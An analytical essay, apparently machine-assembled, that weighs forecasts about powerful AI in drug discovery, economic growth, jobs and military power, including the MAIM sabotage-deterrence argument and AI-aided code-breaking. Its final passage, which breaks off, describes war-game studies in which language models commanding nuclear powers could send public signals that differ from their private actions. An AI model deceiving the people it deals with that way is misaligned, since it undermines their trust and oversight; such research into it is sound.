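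The US government made a more modest promise when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The Department of Energy will train AI on federal scientific data and connect it to the national laboratories' supercomputers and to robotic laboratories. The department wants to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which means growth of about 7 percent a year, whereas Amodei expects biology to move ten times as fast. Trump's order also set a deadline of 270 days, or August 2026, for a first demonstration on one scientific problem. The demonstration can show that the equipment works, but there is no agreed way to measure whether American science has become twice as productive.

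### Diagnosis

The best evidence in medicine concerns diagnosis, where researchers can compare an answer with a known one. Microsoft published a study in *Science* on 22 October 2026 that used simulated patients. Its AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians each worked through cases by asking questions and ordering tests before they settled on a diagnosis. This is closer to a doctor's work than an exam question that supplies all the facts at the start. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives these results:

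| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83 percent | 36 percent, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80 percent | 47 percent |

The hard cases exaggerate the system's advantage. The journal chooses them because they are puzzling, and a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Access to references may also matter a great deal. In an earlier version of the study, from June 2025, physicians who could not consult references solved only 20 percent of the journal's cases. The emergency cases are a fairer guide, and the system's lead of 33 percentage points on those is still very large.

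A simulated patient doesn't forget symptoms, refuse a test or get worse while waiting for the result. A trial in real hospitals would have to show that patients recover more often, which is harder than showing that the diagnosis is right. Still, better diagnosis could help people soon, because many of the diseases already have treatments. But Amodei's forecast depends mostly on diseases that remain incurable, and better diagnosis would do nothing for those.

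### AI-designed drugs in trials

New treatments have to pass clinical trials. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe, usually in a small number of people. Phase 2 gives the first real indication of whether it works, and phase 3 tests it in many more patients. About one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted results up to the end of 2023. Between 80 and 90 percent of drugs discovered with AI succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40 percent succeeded in phase 2, close to the usual rate, though only about ten drugs had finished that phase. If the pattern holds, AI is already good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but no better than chemists at choosing ones that treat disease.

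Results for individual drugs since then have been mixed:

- **Rentosertib**, from Insilico Medicine, treats a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped to choose both the molecule and the protein it acts on. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so chance may explain part of the difference.
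- **Zasocitinib**, from Takeda, succeeded in phase 3 trials against psoriasis in December 2025. Its discoverers relied heavily on simulations of physics, so it is debatable whether AI designed it.
- **REC-994**, an existing compound that Recursion chose for a brain disease with the help of AI, looked encouraging at first. Recursion abandoned it in May 2025 when longer-term data did not confirm the benefit.

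### How much faster discovery would help

To see why trials matter so much, suppose a drug takes 5 years to discover and 7.5 years (the middle of Amodei's range) to get through trials and approval.

| What AI changes | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 years | 7.5 years | 12.5 years | 1 |
| Discovery is 10 times faster | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 1.6 |
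| Discovery is instant | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Discovery is 10 times faster, trials twice as fast | 0.5 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 2.9 |
| Both are 10 times faster | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 10 |

If discovery became ten times faster, it would take six months, so making it instant would save only that much more. If trials stayed as slow as they are now, no drug that entered them after powerful AI arrived could reach the market within five years of AI's arrival. To reach the market within ten years, a drug would have to enter trials in the first two and a half.

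The calculation measures how long one drug takes to reach patients, not how many drugs reach them each year. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates and hospitals could test them all at the same time, ten times as many drugs would reach patients each year after the initial delay. But trials need money, staff and above all patients, who are scarce for rare diseases. If 20 percent of drugs passed trials instead of 10, the same hospitals and patients would yield twice as many treatments, even if no trial became shorter.

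### Could trials become faster?

Amodei thinks AI can ease this bottleneck, partly because drugs with larger effects need smaller trials. A common rule of thumb is that a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each of its two groups, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the typical variation between patients. The trial needs about 400 patients per group if d is 0.2, 100 if it is 0.4, and 25 if it is 0.8.

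Smaller trials recruit faster, but researchers still have to wait for a slow disease to progress. Small trials can also miss rare side effects. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works.

Covid-19 vaccines support Amodei's point but also show its limits. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, so the work after the design took 11 months instead of the usual 7.5 years. It helped that the vaccine was highly effective, that governments paid for factories in advance, and that the trial phases overlapped. The virus was also spreading so widely that unvaccinated volunteers soon fell ill, whereas researchers testing a drug for Alzheimer's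 disease may wait years to see a difference.

Amodei also proposes replacing slow experiments with simulation. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions of how the body absorbs a drug, which doses to try and whether a drug is toxic. He wants them to do the same for "synthetic control arms", in which a model predicts how patients would have done without the drug, so that fewer people need a placebo. He also wants more surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and brain diseases. These are early measurements, such as a blood test, that stand in for a later outcome such as survival.

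Surrogates could save the most time, but they can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would prevent deaths. In a large trial of that assumption, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on the placebo. Researchers usually have to wait for the real outcome at least once to find out whether a new surrogate is reliable. Reform can therefore start right away with better ways of predicting doses, but it will take longer for ageing.

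More fundamentally, drug-development researchers question whether the industry is short of candidate drugs. Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, although chemists had become vastly faster at making and screening molecules. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Jim Bosley traced much of the problem to laboratory and animal tests that poorly predict results in people. They calculated that raising the correlation between such a test and the human result by 0.1 can be worth as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano similarly argued in 2021 that AI would add more value by reducing failures in trials than by making discovery faster or cheaper.

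This is a strong objection to companies that promise only to deliver more molecules sooner. It is weaker against Amodei, who expects AI to understand the biology better and so choose better drugs. There is some evidence that better knowledge helps. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics supported the link between their target and the disease. The phase 2 results up to 2023 showed no sign that AI had provided such knowledge, but the AI behind those drugs was much weaker than today's, so the results are poor evidence of what powerful AI could do.

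### What would settle the matter

The success rate in phase 2 trials would be more informative than the number of new molecules designed. Suppose 30 percent of ordinary drugs pass that phase. If AI raised the rate to 40 percent, researchers would need results from about 170 drugs to be reasonably sure of the improvement. If it raised the rate to 60 percent, they would need about 20. So a large effect of the kind Amodei expects should show up fairly early, but a small one could take many years to detect.

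Companies could test simulation without waiting for new laws. Before each conventional trial, they could publish a model's predictions of the best dose, the side effects and the size of the benefit, then compare them with the results. If the predictions kept coming true, regulators would have good grounds for dropping some of the tests. Repeated failures would suggest that medicine is held back by a lack of data from people rather than a lack of intelligence.

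The enzymes that Claude found need laboratory work to show what they do and whether they are useful. In materials science, a good sign would be a product on sale that contains a compound AI predicted before anyone had made it. Amodei's forecast as a whole will take longer to judge. But if powerful AI arrives by 2028 and drugs still take seven or eight years to get through trials, it will be clear by the early 2030s that few of the promised cures can arrive on time.

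## Would business and the economy change as claimed?

Office work could change much sooner than medicine because processing an insurance claim or preparing accounts doesn't require waiting for patients' bodies to respond, as a drug trial does. AI companies expect this, but their leaders disagree about what would happen to current office workers. Most economists expect much less change because they doubt premise 4 in the companies' case, that most fields would speed up greatly.

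### What the companies expect

In his June 2026 policy essay, Amodei argued that AI could bring "extremely rapid and robust economic growth" if it can do most cognitive tasks far better than people. He has predicted that one person will be able to create a billion-dollar company, and says teams of a few people already run businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

Amodei is much gloomier about jobs. Business Chief's *Why OpenAI thinks AI Investment Could Reshape the Economy* quotes his warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. People who lost jobs to earlier technologies eventually found other work, but Amodei thinks AI may be different because it can replace human thinking in general and is spreading faster. He therefore sees a "decent possibility" of large and lasting job loss. The economy might then settle into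 very fast growth with very high inequality. He wants governments to slow the losses first, for example by making up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If demand for labour fell permanently, they would have to support a large part of the workforce long term.

Zuckerberg predicts "more employment over time rather than less" in Meta's August essay. He expects smaller but far more numerous companies, because people with capable agents could start businesses without raising money or building large teams. Fore (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an ‘abundance of jobs’*, lists careers Zuckerberg foresees, such as running one-person design studios and working as "personal biologists" who develop treatments for individuals.

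He argues that limited computing power will protect existing jobs. Suppose a large computer could spend an hour doing either $50 worth of bookkeeping or $1,000 worth of work on an invention. The owner will choose the invention, so a human bookkeeper will still have a job even if the computer is better at bookkeeping. Economists call this comparative advantage.

But the argument from comparative advantage works only while computing stays scarce, because no employer will pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. Genewein and colleagues assume that the price of AI work falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $50 would cost about 5 cents five years later. People would probably still have something useful to do, but it might not pay enough to live on. Amodei knows the argument but thinks change may be too fast for it to hold. Zuckerberg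 himself expects a much harder transition if the companies that focus on automating office work take the lead.

OpenAI has published papers that fit both views. In April 2026 it proposed a fund that would pay citizens a share of the gains from AI, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, and trials of a four-day week at full pay, according to The Decoder. It proposed the tax changes because taxes on wages fund much of the American welfare system, and it warned that this revenue could collapse as AI does more of the work (Fortune, 2026).

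OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (September 2026) is more optimistic. It describes an economy in which people set goals and judge results while agents do most of the steps between, and cheaper work leads companies to attempt more rather than employ fewer people. OpenAI still sees two dangers. Agents may take over the simple tasks through which beginners learn a profession, and there may be a "conversion gap" between people who can turn AI into income and those who can't. In June, the 10% of business customers that used AI most generated 8.3 times as much AI output per user as typical customers, up from 2.6 times in January, though this measures activity rather than value.

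### How economists turn tasks into growth

Economists usually start with a simple rule. If a new technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the saving on each. Daron Acemoglu of MIT applied the rule to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

1. Earlier research suggested that AI could affect about 20 percent of the work in the American economy.
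2. Companies would find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of that within ten years, which is 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. In experiments, AI had cut labour costs by about 27 percent. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the saving on each task would be about 14 percent.
4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14 percent gives a gain of roughly 0.7 percent over ten years.

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year, too little for anyone to notice. Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, but his figures describe the AI of 2023 and early 2024, not superintelligence. The table uses his method with different figures.

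| Assumption | Saving across the economy | Extra output from the same resources | Extra growth per year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 percent of tasks become 14 percent cheaper | 0.7 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.07 points |
| Half of all tasks become 50 percent cheaper | 25 percent | 33 percent | 2.9 points |
| Half of all tasks cost nothing | 50 percent | 100 percent | 7.2 points |

A 25 percent saving allows a third more output because work that used to cost $100 now costs $75. The second row would more than double America's usual growth rate, so most of the disagreement comes from the numbers people put into the formula. Other economists using similar methods reached figures between Acemoglu's and the second row's. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year and another of 0.5 to 1.3.

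### Bottlenecks or acceleration

The last row of the table shows that even if AI did half of all work for free, output would only double, because people would still have to do the other half.

The economist William Baumol explained why activities whose productivity grows slowly take up a growing share of spending. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's time, while factories need far fewer workers for each product, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Farming, by contrast, once employed most people and is now so productive that it makes up only a small part of a rich economy. In this model, the tasks that are hardest to automate eventually determine how fast the economy grows.

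If the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, and people move to the tasks that AI cannot do, the most that output can grow is:

largest possible increase = 1 / (1 − s)

If AI does 50 percent of tasks at no cost, output can double. At 90 percent it can grow tenfold, and at 99 percent a hundredfold. A tenfold increase over ten years would mean growth of 26 percent a year, faster than any large economy has sustained. Over 50 years it would mean 4.7 percent a year. So the bottleneck of work left to people doesn't rule out extraordinary growth, unless that share of work is large or shrinks slowly.

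The rival model describes an economy in which AI and robots can do all the work, including building more robots. Doubling the machines in that economy would double output. At present, doubling machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by only about a quarter, because people have to operate them.

Suppose such an economy has $3 of machines and buildings for every $1 it produces in a year. It invests a fifth of its output, or 20 cents, and loses 15 cents to wear and tear, so it grows by 1.7 percent a year. Now suppose AI researchers make the machines twice as productive. The same $3 then produces $2, and investment rises to 40 cents while wear and tear stays at 15 cents, so growth rises to 8.3 percent. Another doubling raises it to 21.7 percent. A larger economy can also afford more AI researchers, who may produce the next doubling sooner.

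According to Karger and colleagues, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed economic models of AI and found that growth could keep accelerating if AI automated both production and research. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. In one of Korinek's own models, productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

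Thorstad's doubts about endless acceleration apply here too, since good ideas may become harder to find. Land, energy and minerals would also become scarce at some point. The two models contradict each other less than they seem to, because as s approaches 100 percent, the bottleneck disappears and the first model turns into the second. The main disagreement is about whether people will keep doing some essential work, and for how long. A superintelligence without robots would leave them a great deal of it, from wiring houses to lifting patients.

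### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed recent survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast American economic growth for the five years leading up to 2030 and the five years leading up to 2050. They gave an overall forecast, then one for a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as a person could. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records, and 401 members of the public.

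| Median forecast of yearly growth | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid | Range for 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5 to 7.1 |

The range runs from the median of people's low estimates to the median of their high ones. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. If it happened, they expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

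Most of the disagreement about the long run came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Better AI test scores alone will therefore not persuade many of the sceptics. The economists mentioned slow adoption, ageing populations, infrastructure shortages and the gradual effects of earlier technologies.

Their forecast for the rapid scenario still looks low. Growth of 3.5 percent a year instead of 2.5 percent would make the economy about 21 percent larger after 20 years. In the bottleneck model, AI could produce that gain by doing about 18 percent of all tasks for free, yet in the rapid scenario it surpasses people at most tasks before those 20 years begin. The economists must be assuming very slow adoption, or severe shortages of something other than skill. Either is possible, but neither can be inferred from the history of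 technologies that replaced only some kinds of work.

Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, although Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to correct for some differences between those who responded and those who didn't. The medians also don't show extreme views. One superforecaster in the survey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy about 260 times as large. At the economists' 3.5 percent, it would double.

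### Adoption and profits

Surveys of AI use give very different figures, depending on whom they ask.

| What the survey measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18 percent |
| The same, counting each firm by its number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32 percent |
| American firms using AI | Reported December 2026 | 25 percent |
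| American employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | Third quarter of 2026 | 53 percent |
| American employees using AI at work daily | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 percent |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 2026 | 37 percent |

The first two figures come from a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and the third comes from Census data cited in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup published the employee figures in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). The last figure is from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*.

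An increase from 18 to 25 percent of firms in about a year is fast for a business technology. Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because the Census Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and since November 2025 has asked whether they use it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The survey also counts a firm that writes one advertisement with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around agents.

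McKinsey's 37 percent is more discouraging because it did not rise over the previous year, even though the models improved greatly. One likely reason is that AI speeds up the parts of a job that one person controls. OpenAI's September paper cites an experiment with 6,000 office workers in which AI cut time spent on email by about three hours a week but did not significantly reduce time in meetings. Profits are also an imperfect measure, because competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers.

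### Jobs

Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs has not come true yet, though the five years are not over. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that the bank Goldman Sachs thinks large layoffs are merely delayed. Companies have blamed AI for 208,000 job cuts since May 2023, but for only about 1,200 in October 2026, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. Building data centres has created 319,000 jobs. Subtracting the cuts from the new jobs would be wrong, because companies choose what to blame for layoffs and construction jobs end when a data centre is finished.

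AI may be having a larger effect on hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that America had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap came from hires that companies never made. The two organisations named AI as a possible cause, but it is unlikely to have started the decline, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 only in March 2023 and very few firms had put it to use by April.

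Studies of young workers have found similar results, which are open to the same doubt. Karger and colleagues describe American research that found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was no larger at employers that had adopted AI. The Danish result is good evidence that something other than AI was partly responsible, at least before companies had today's agents.

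A year with few layoffs may also be weak evidence against job losses from AI. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about one in 11 workers, but notes that companies have usually delayed automation layoffs until recessions, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### What customers pay

AI companies' sales are growing much faster than their customers' profits. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Quarterly growth had slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, which would still multiply revenue by nearly five in a year.

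This is strong evidence that customers find AI useful, since they could stop paying. But four such quarters would bring in only $68 billion, about 0.06 percent of what the world produces in a year. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, or 13 years of revenue at the current rate. The company has in effect bet on very fast growth, and would struggle to pay if it grew only as fast as an ordinary successful software company.

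### Productivity

If AI were already transforming the economy, each hour of work should produce noticeably more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. That is how much it would rise in a year if the quarter's pace continued. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.4 percent. It has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

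Productivity growth has recovered from a weak period to about its long-run average. AI may have contributed, but part of the improvement came before ChatGPT existed, and the bureau does not identify a cause. The first quarterly estimates are also unreliable. For example, the bureau originally put the third-quarter rate at 3.6 percent and later revised it.

Workers have received little of the recent gain. After inflation, hourly pay rose 0.7 percent over the year. Employees' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. This is consistent with Amodei's forecast, but the share had been falling for about two decades before companies adopted modern AI.

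### Telling the two models apart

These figures would look much the same whether or not superintelligence was about to transform the economy. They mostly show what happens when people use AI as a tool, because today's agents still fail at much open-ended professional work. In the bottleneck formula, the largest gains come last. Automating the first half of all tasks doubles output, while raising the automated share from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten. In the accelerating model, growth can start below 2 percent. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore consistent with both models, as well as with Acemoglu's.

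Pay in jobs that AI cannot do would show more clearly whether bottlenecks are limiting growth. If they are, employers will compete for electricians, nurses and other workers who remain scarce, and their pay should rise quickly. If AI and robots are instead replacing labour everywhere, pay in those jobs will also fall behind, even as output grows faster.

Economists can use productivity figures to test claims of large gains from AI quickly, but they can hardly test claims of small ones. If annual growth typically strays from its trend by 1.5 percentage points, they would need only about two years of data to detect the 2.9-point rise that would result if AI did half of all tasks at half the cost. They would need nearly 2,000 years of data to detect Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points.

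The next recession will test Goldman Sachs' explanation for the missing layoffs. If companies then cut far more jobs in occupations exposed to AI than they did in earlier recessions, and don't refill them in the recovery, Amodei's fear of lasting job loss will be much more credible. The prediction about tiny firms is easier to check, because tax authorities already collect revenue and staff figures. They could publish each year how many companies with fewer than ten employees earn more than $100 million, and how many people those companies' larger competitors still employ.

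## Would superintelligence decide wars and the balance of power?

In war, a country's strength relative to its opponent matters more than its absolute strength. If AI doubled every country's output, they would all be richer but no safer from their neighbours. A country's neighbours would have good reason to worry, however, if AI doubled that country's output of weapons and no one else's. The security case for building superintelligence first therefore depends on both what it could do and how long one country would have it alone.

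Strategists use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom linked this advantage to the speed of AI progress. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, the leading project would probably complete the transition before any rival had begun it. If the transition took years, several projects might go through it at the same time, and none could dictate to the others.

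### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

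Aschenbrenner argues that a billion automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence might then give as great a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and a few months might be enough if AI improved explosively. He expects robot factories to build billions of drones from the new designs.

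Amodei made a similar case in his June 2026 policy essay. He imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses that assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science, and still has half left. A country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares AI chips among its members, denies them to adversaries and gradually admits any country that meets its standards.

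A lead like the one in the Gulf War would take a much smaller speed-up in research than a lead like that of Marines over swordsmen. Suppose weapons research became ten times as fast, as Amodei expects of biology, and a rival got the same speed-up three years later. In those three years the leader would make 30 years of progress and the rival three, so the rival would stay 27 years behind, which is about the gap in the Gulf War. Swordsmen and Marines are some 450 years apart, and opening a gap that large over the same three years would take a speed-up of about 150 times.

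| Lead in AI | Lead in weapon designs if research is 10 times faster | If research is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 years | 58 years |
| 1 year | 9 years | 99 years |
| 3 years | 27 years | 297 years |

The figures cover only weapon designs, which someone still has to build. Even so, Aschenbrenner and Amodei's argument requires a long lead, very fast research, or a fair amount of both, rather than a godlike AI.

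### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that any country could seek such dominance without provoking an attack from its rivals. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief.

They separate two levels of dominance. With the lower one, a state could defeat others in anything short of nuclear war, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure. With the higher one, which they call a strategic monopoly, it could also cancel out its rivals' nuclear weapons. Their argument then runs as follows:

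1. A state that sees a rival approach superintelligence has two reasons for fear. The rival may lose control of the AI, which endangers everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else.
2. The state would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait.
3. It has many ways to do so. It can spy on the project, secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's cooling or power by computer, bomb the building, or threaten unrelated targets.
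4. Protecting the project is very hard. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and saboteurs could strike during construction.
5. Every state expects its rivals to stop a bid for monopoly, so none makes one.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it is already the default. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections to prevent attacks on sites that only run chatbots.

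Critics doubt that the conditions for deterrence exist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, points out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in rival governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles, and the stand-off would become dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, but they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

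Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that bombing is probably unnecessary. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a state could sabotage one without leaving obvious signs. This would help the saboteur avoid retaliation, but it would also weaken the deterrent, because rivals won't be deterred by an attack they mistake for an accident.

American companies have since spent heavily pursuing superintelligence, apparently without expecting China to wreck their data centres. Either the threat is weaker than Hendrycks and colleagues believed, or no project has yet come close enough to alarm a rival.

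### Cyber operations and code-breaking

Better AI would affect cyber operations soonest, because software doesn't have to be built in a factory. Amodei says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" by showing how well AI can find weaknesses in software. More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

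Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded software flaws. That share has barely changed, but the number of recorded flaws has doubled, so attackers have exploited twice as many, or about 1,400 so far in 2026. Repairs are also falling behind. Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI had 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the people who maintain the software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). A country with much better AI could probably find flaws in a rival's systems faster than the rival could repair them.

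Cyberattacks have so far done more to help armies than to replace them. Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems as it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but still failed to take Kyiv. An attack also reveals to defenders the software flaw it exploits. A single enormous attack launched alongside an invasion might do far more damage, but nobody has tried one on that scale.

AI has made progress in code-breaking too. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers and a candidate for an American standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of the keys, which for a 128-bit key, for example, would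 cut the work of breaking it from 2^128 steps to 2^64. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

RSA, a widely used encryption system, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its prime factors. In September, researchers using AI agents twice broke the public record for factoring such a number, raising it from 829 bits to 862 and then 896, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that many organisations with large fleets of chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

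Neither result exposes modern military communications. Nobody had put HAWK into use, and American standards ruled out 1,024-bit keys more than ten years ago. By the usual estimates, the 2,048-bit keys that replaced them are about four billion times as hard to break. Old equipment with short keys and encrypted messages that spy agencies recorded years ago and can now read are more exposed. Defenders can also use the same AI to find a weakness before anyone depends on the system, as happened with HAWK.

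### Weapons and factories

Better weapons matter only once an army has enough of them. The United States made about 14,000 large artillery shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine. The US Army aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025, but was making only about 40,000 that summer. Everybody involved knew how to make shells, but they lacked machine tools, explosives and finished factories, which even ten million geniuses would have needed time to get.

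Aschenbrenner, like Altman, expects robots to build the factories. This depends on how quickly robots can multiply, and it may favour China over the United States, the country he wants to win. He notes that China added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) says that China also leads in robots, while the United States leads in private investment. If production is the bottleneck, a country with slightly worse AI and far more factories could win a long war.

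New software for existing weapons is the exception. Some Ukrainian drones use small AI models to stay on target after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link, and engineers can improve these models without building new drones. But these are narrow systems, so their success is weak evidence about the military value of general intelligence.

### Intelligence and planning

The American armed forces already use general-purpose AI models. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic has said that defence and intelligence agencies use its model Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyber operations. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It is unclear how much Claude contributed, and American forces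 captured Panama's Manuel Noriega in 1990 without such help.

That January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first" and wanted AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and courts disagreed that spring over whether the label could stand while the case continued.

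Both sides' conduct suggests how useful the models are in war. The Pentagon cared enough about Claude to fight over its terms, but also thought it could do without the model. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons largely because he considered today's AI too unreliable to run them. In his June essay, he accepts that there is a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries, as long as courts or senior officers can stop them.

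A large intelligence agency collects many more photographs and intercepted calls than its staff can examine. AI can search all of them, so far better AI could clear up some of the confusion of war. Predicting what an enemy will do is harder, because the enemy may not have decided yet, and there is no data on a decision that hasn't been made. Even at forecasting public events, the best AI systems in 2026 were about as good as the best people. Amodei's example of an air force with too few planes applies here, because ten million strategists who share the same few facts about the enemy may do little better than a hundred.

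### Language models in nuclear war games

Researchers have tested how language models behave as commanders in imaginary crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ.

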